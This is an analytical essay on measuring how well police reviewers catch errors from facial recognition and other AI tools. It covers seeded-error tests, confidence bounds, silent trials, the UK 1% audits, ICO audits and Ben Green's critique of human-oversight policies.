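A police agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by giving them AI outputs it already knows to be right or wrong. Few agencies seem to do this. British guidance covers how to test the software, and British auditors mostly examine policies, training and records. A force could follow the guidance and pass an audit without learning whether its operators would notice that two faces matched by the software have different ears.

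### The software, the reviewer and the two together

The National Physical Laboratory tested the national database's software but not the people who review its results. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says policing was "confident that established training, processes and operational practices protect the public" from the software's bias, but the laboratory's results can't show whether they do.

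An agency has to test its reviewers on the kinds of mistakes its own software makes, displayed the way the software displays them. Testing reviewers on ordinary pictures without the software can underestimate how many wrong alerts they will accept. Suppose that 3% of alerts are wrong, and that reviewers in such a test wrongly accept 20% of mismatched faces. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that 0.6% of alerts will be wrong and still get past a reviewer. But the software's mistakes are mostly lookalikes, and reviewers see them on a screen that already labels them a match. If reviewers accept 60% of those mistakes, the share of alerts that are wrong and get past a reviewer is 1.8%.

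The agency also has to run the test on its own pictures. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) tells British forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, even if it has already been tested extensively. In Scotland, reviewers found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images from 2019 to 2024 was unusable for forensic facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. A laboratory test with sharp photographs would reveal little about how well searches of those images work.

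Results can change a great deal outside the laboratory. The National Physical Laboratory found that the live Corsight system Essex Police used recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist. Essex then published an experiment with paid actors in which the system recognised 50.7% at the force's operational threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The experiment measured the software, but a force could also use actors to test its officers, by sending someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist past the camera.

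In its guidance, the College of Policing also covers bias, security and whether staff can explain a tool's decisions, but it does not ask forces to measure how many of the tool's errors their staff catch. For software that turns interview transcripts into witness statements, the College suggests giving the same transcript to the tool and to an experienced member of staff, then showing both versions to an expert in random order and asking which is better. This fairly tests the tool's writing, but an expert who saw only the two statements could easily prefer a fluent one that leaves out an alibi.

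### Two reviewers who each reject 50 alerts

Agencies can easily count how often reviewers override a system, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewers catch its errors. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts, 50 of them wrong, and three reviewers each go through all of them. The first accepts every alert and catches no errors. The second rejects 50 alerts at random and catches about 2 or 3 of the wrong ones. The third also rejects 50, but examines the alerts carefully and catches 40 of the wrong ones.

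| | Random reviewer | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong alerts caught, out of 50 | 2 or 3 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong alerts passed to officers | 47 or 48 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct alerts rejected, out of 950 | 47 or 48 | 10 | 0 |
| Share of all decisions that were right | about 90.5% | 98% | 95% |

The random reviewer overrides alerts at the same rate as the careful one but protects almost nobody. About 5% of the alerts she accepts are wrong, the same share as if no one had checked them.

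Overall accuracy is misleading too, because the reviewer who accepts everything scores 95%. The College of Policing warns forces not to judge tools that look for rare events by their accuracy, and recommends precision and recall instead. The same reasoning applies to reviewers, because the mistakes they look for are rare. For a reviewer, recall is the share of wrong alerts that she rejects, and precision is the share of her rejections that were justified. The careful reviewer scores 80% on both, while the random one scores about 5% on both.

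A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 5% to 1%, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking the alerts. To tell the difference, the agency has to know which alerts were wrong.

### Planting errors

An agency that seeds errors into its examiners' work knows which results are wrong. For a face search, it could photograph a volunteer whose picture is not in the database, reduce the photograph to the quality of a real still, and run the search. Every candidate the software returns is then wrong. The examiner receives the list among the day's ordinary work and records a decision. Because the candidates are real people with custody records, a supervisor who knows which cases are seeded must stop any accepted candidate before the name reaches a detective. Afterwards the agency counts how many seeded cases led the examiner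 to accept a candidate.

The agency also has to plant correct matches, for instance by adding an older picture of another volunteer to the database. Otherwise an examiner could get a perfect score by rejecting every match. With both kinds of test case, the agency can calculate sensitivity and response bias, and so determine whether an examiner is good at telling faces apart or merely cautious.

The planted mistakes must be ones that a careful person could miss, unlike the mentions of squirrels that Draft One plants. A draft report could omit an alibi that the officer can hear on the recording. A licence-plate reader alert could have one wrong character, or the right number but the wrong state.

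Too many seeded errors can distort the test, because reviewers who keep finding errors may check more carefully than usual. Western Australia's cameras raised 292 alerts in a little over four months, and 9 were wrong. Adding 60 seeded errors to that trial would have raised the share of wrong alerts from 3% to about 20%. Adding 9 would have raised it only to 6%, but at that rate police would need nearly two and a half years to seed 60. They could go faster by also planting correct alerts, but keeping the share at 6% with 60 seeded errors would take about 800 of them, and reviewers would have to be paid for the time spent checking them.

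Staff should know that the agency plants errors, but not when. If a single miss leads to discipline, reviewers will protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, including some correct matches.

### What 60 out of 60 proves

Suppose a reviewer catches all 60 seeded errors. She may still miss some errors in the long run. If her true miss rate were 5%, her chance of catching 60 in a row would be

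0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times = 0.046, or 4.6%.

A perfect score would therefore be unlikely at a miss rate of 5%, but not at 2% or 3%. Statisticians would say that after a perfect score, the agency can be 95% confident that her miss rate is below about 5%. For a perfect score on *n* seeds, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate, *m*, is the solution of (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is large, *m* is roughly 3/*n*.

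| Errors planted, all caught | Highest miss rate still allowed, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The first two rows show why an agency can't just wait for real mistakes to test its human check. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Even if an officer spotted that error at once, the agency would learn almost nothing about how many errors its officers would catch in future. The Metropolitan Police had 10 false alerts in a year. Even if its officers had caught all ten, their true miss rate could still have been as high as 26%.

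A few misses widen the range. A unit that catches 57 of 60 seeds has a measured miss rate of 5%, but its true rate could be about 12%. A weak reviewer can also go unnoticed in the total. If ten people receive six seeds each, and nine catch all of theirs while the tenth catches three, the unit still scores 57 out of 60. Six seeds are too few to judge the tenth reviewer, so the agency should give that person more.

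Whether a 5% miss rate is acceptable depends on how the force uses the candidates its reviewers pass. At that rate, reviewers who see 1,000 wrong candidates a year will pass 50 of them to detectives. That is much less dangerous if detectives always find independent evidence before acting than if the force sends officers straight to the candidate's home. The College of Policing tells forces to weigh the harm of false positives and false negatives in the setting where they will use a tool. An agency should weigh its reviewers' errors in the same way and set the pass mark before it sees the results.

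### Blind rechecks and silent trials

In a blind recheck, the agency draws a random sample of past decisions in real cases, including rejections, removes the first examiner's answers and gives the pictures to someone else. It then investigates any disagreements, using evidence that has emerged since.

Two examiners can have a high agreement rate without checking alerts carefully. If each accepts 90% of alerts without looking, by chance they will both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Examiners who agree may also have made the same mistake about the same lookalike. A recheck is therefore better at finding careless or inconsistent work than at finding mistakes that any examiner would make. The agency can also give examiners their own cases again after a few weeks to see whether they reach the same answer.

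In a silent trial, staff run the system on live data but nobody acts on the output. The College of Policing recommends a similar method called beta testing. The force first locks the software so that it can't change during the test. A small group of officers then tries the tool on live data, and the force must ensure that the outputs have no effect on the public. To test the human check this way, the force would have each officer record whether to accept or reject an output, and later compare those answers with what turned out to be true.

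Silent trials work well for risk scores. Police could store the score for a woman like Ana, let an officer assess her without seeing it, and compare both forecasts with what happened over the following months, though any protection she received would still affect the result. Silent trials are harder with live cameras because police never learn who most passers-by were, so they need volunteers whose identities they know. They also have to decide beforehand what to do if the system flags a man wanted for murder, because under the College's rule they would have to let him walk past. Using old footage reduces that problem but also removes the time pressure. In any silent trial, officers know that their decisions cannot lead to anyone being detained, so they may decide differently than they would in real use.

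### Timing a cancelled alert

An agency can send out a practice alert, have staff cancel it, and record when each person who heard about it learns of the cancellation. The drill is meant to prevent a repeat of Baltimore County, where officers responded to a gun alert without knowing that staff had cancelled it. It should include someone forwarding a screenshot of the alert, because the system's log covers only the people who received the alert directly. Everyone who could send a patrol must know that it is an exercise.

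The slowest person's time matters more than the average. If 14 of 15 people hear of the cancellation within a minute and the last hears after 20, the average is just over two minutes, but the last person may be the officer on the way to the school. Repeating the drill at a shift change, or when a key staff member is on leave, would show whether the arrangement depends on one person answering the phone.

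### Britain's 1% audits

Police can also review the decisions their systems log. In England and Wales, forces must audit 1% of their retrospective facial recognition records. The inspectors' report of November 2026 included National Police Chiefs' Council figures on how many forces did so, and LBC published those figures.

| What the force did | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
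| Audited more than 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the national database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Of the 43 forces, two audited exactly the required number and ten audited more, so 12 met the minimum. Some of the 22 forces may have done audits but not reported them properly. The nine forces with no auditor, or with an auditor who could not open the database, are harder to excuse. These returns show whether somebody examined the records, but not how often the people who checked the matches made mistakes.

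A fixed percentage is also a poor way to set the size of an audit, because what an audit can detect depends mainly on how many records it covers. Police make more than 300,000 search requests a year, and several forces make fewer than 1,000, according to Biometric Update. Under the 1% rule, a force with 25,000 requests audits 250 and a force with 900 audits nine. If 2% of records contain a serious mistake, the larger force has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one, while the smaller force has a 17% chance. Requiring every force to audit a minimum number of records would help more than raising the percentage slightly.

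To judge an operator's decision, an auditor also needs to see what the operator saw, not just a record that they accepted a candidate. A useful log contains the probe image, all the candidates, the match threshold, the time the operator spent, the operator's decision and, once known, the outcome of the case. Time stamps can show that an operator approved a match in two seconds, but a longer review wasn't necessarily careful.

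Some forces may not have such records. Big Brother Watch takes the inspectors' report to mean that forces aren't recording how they use the technology, so a person could become a suspect without a documented reason. The inspectors singled out FaceReveal, software used by West Yorkshire Police, as effective for managing and analysing searches. They want the audit requirements reviewed by 30 June 2027 and, by the end of that year, national requirements for the data that forces collect.

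### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO began auditing police facial recognition in 2025. Computer Weekly pointed out that the Metropolitan Police had first used live facial recognition in August 2016. The ICO's first five audits, which the forces agreed to, covered Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire, Greater Manchester, and South Wales and Gwent together.

The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that forces generally had a documented legal basis and complied better in live deployments than in retrospective searches. Areas needing urgent attention included senior oversight, training, record-keeping, and checks on accuracy and bias. The auditors made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*, Greater Manchester received only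 a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined staff roles.

The audit of the Metropolitan Police followed in November 2026. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the ICO rated both live and retrospective use "reasonable". The ICO made 11 recommendations on live facial recognition and 18 on retrospective searches, and the three it marked urgent were all about retrospective searches. The data protection officer seemed "detached" from overseeing those searches. For live deployments, the force did not refresh its staff's training or keep an official record of who had completed it. Without that record, the Met would struggle to tell whether trained officers catch more errors than untrained ones.

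These ratings do not measure how well anyone compares faces. In the first five audits, the ICO's staff read policies, interviewed people, inspected records and watched demonstrations. Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* quotes the ICO's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, who praised the forces after the first audit for having "human oversight from trained staff". She was confirming that people took part in the decisions. A force could earn a good rating while its reviewers missed half the wrong matches, because a data-protection audit isn't designed to detect that.

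The ICO is also monitoring cases in which incorrect matches harm people, but this will reveal only the mistakes that somebody discovers. In the ICO's own research, described in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use of the technology, and 35% named officer training. People whom police might stop depend on the combined accuracy of the camera and the officer.

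### Has any force published a test of its checkers?

None of the police forces discussed so far appears to have published a test in which it planted errors and counted how many its reviewers caught. A force may have run one privately, or published one that attracted little notice.

The closest example of such a test for facial recognition is Fussey and Murray's observation of the Metropolitan Police's trials in 2018 and 2019. Police rejected 16 alerts and stopped 14 people whom the cameras had misidentified. Even if all 16 rejections were right, police caught at most 16 of 30 wrong alerts, or 53%. The true figure could be lower, because nobody established who the 16 rejected people were. The trials are also old, and the Met has since changed its software and settings. For written reports, the closest example is the Carnegie Mellon exercise in which experienced officers missed many planted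 errors, but it was run by researchers rather than a police force.

Forces have reason to keep such results private, because defence lawyers would cite a published miss rate of 20% in cross-examination. But a defendant identified through a face search has good reason to want that rate, and a force could publish it without revealing the test pictures. Outside researchers could also ask for it. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, sets out a way for outsiders to assess whether police deployments follow known practices for safe and ethical use, and such an audit could include evidence that the human check works.

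### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm even when agencies follow them. He argues that people usually can't do what the policies expect, because they accept bad advice from algorithms and also override good advice. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. The agency and the vendor can both say that a person makes the final decision, and the blame for a mistake falls on an official who had little control over the system.

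Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting one. The public or its representatives would then review both claims.

British police forces lobbied to keep the national database's biased settings, and the promise of a human check made this known flaw easier to defend. The laboratory's tests had not measured how many errors that check caught. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion warning that human review is not a feasible corrective in every case, and that people may trust AI more than their own judgement. The AI Act's preamble no longer contains that passage, and the Act does not classify a system as high-risk because its design encourages automation bias.

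One reply to Green is that an imperfect check is better than none. This holds if police would use the software anyway, since the careful reviewer who lets 10 of 50 wrong alerts through still protects 40 people. But if police could not have justified buying the software without promising a human check, that promise leaves the other 10 people worse off. Resolving the disagreement requires knowing what police would have done without the promise, which is rarely easy to establish.

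Police can also reply that their older methods lead to mistakes. HMICFRS notes that face searches have reduced the routine circulation of suspects' pictures through the media, and that officers no longer have to compare images manually. People who answer a media appeal can also name an innocent lookalike. This is a good reason not to compare software with perfection, but comparing it with the older methods requires error rates for both. A search of millions of faces may also find closer lookalikes than any member of the public would.

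A third reply is that oversight can be tested. If reviewers catch nearly all of a large set of realistic errors planted as a test, the human check is effective. That result answers the first step of Green's argument for the system and staff tested, and this reply largely accepts his demand for evidence. Testing doesn't answer objections to a system's purpose. Even if reviewers correctly confirmed every face at a peaceful protest, people could still object to police identifying the protesters.

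### If the check fails

Raising the threshold is the quickest remedy because it sends fewer wrong matches to the reviewers. The remaining ones are likely to be closer lookalikes, so reviewers may miss a larger share of them even as the public becomes safer. Suppose reviewers see 50 wrong matches and miss 20%, so 10 get through. After the threshold rises, they see only 10 and miss half, so 5 get through. The change halves the number of people at risk but also loses some correct matches. The agency should judge it by how many errors reach officers, not by the reviewers' miss rate alone.

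Police can achieve a similar reduction by narrowing how they use the software. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Corsight software, a watchlist of 18,000 images produced a false alert for about one in 5,700 people who were not on it. With 1,800 images the figure was one in 57,000, and the software still recognised 89% of those on the list. Police who shorten a watchlist stop looking for the people they remove, but they don't become worse at finding the rest. A force whose examiners do well with sharp pictures but badly with blurred ones could refuse the blurred ones. Big Brother Watch accepts that there may be a place for retrospective searches if the law limits them as it limits DNA and fingerprinting.

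Restricting the software to serious crimes is less clearly a remedy for a failed check. Police would run fewer searches, but an innocent person suspected of murder may spend far longer in jail than one suspected of shoplifting.

A judge's approval is more useful after a search than before it, when there is no match to question. A judge considering an arrest warrant could ask how often the unit's examiners miss errors and what other evidence police have. However, judicial officers signed the warrants for Robert Dillon and Porcha Woodruff, so a signed warrant doesn't guarantee that anyone asked these questions.

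Suspension gives an agency time to repair the check, provided that it decides what must improve before it resumes. Essex Police identified possible accuracy and bias risks and paused its live deployments after the 77th, on 26 August 2025. The following March, new evaluations opened the way for a relaunch. According to Biometric Update, they covered the software's accuracy and bias, who appears on watchlists, and whether deployments affect crime. Those evaluations were sensible for the problem Essex had found, but an agency that stopped because its officers missed false alerts would also need to retest its officers with new seeds before resuming deployments.

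Of these measures, only a ban would prevent all false matches, but it would also prevent all correct ones. Responding to the British government's consultation, Gikay (2026) lists Matthew Ryder among those who have proposed banning facial recognition in public spaces, and Fussey, Murray and Big Brother Watch among those who favour a moratorium, or temporary stop. A failed test is a strong argument for a moratorium. It supports a permanent ban only if repeated attempts to fix the check also fail, or if using facial recognition would be wrong even with perfectly accurate matches.
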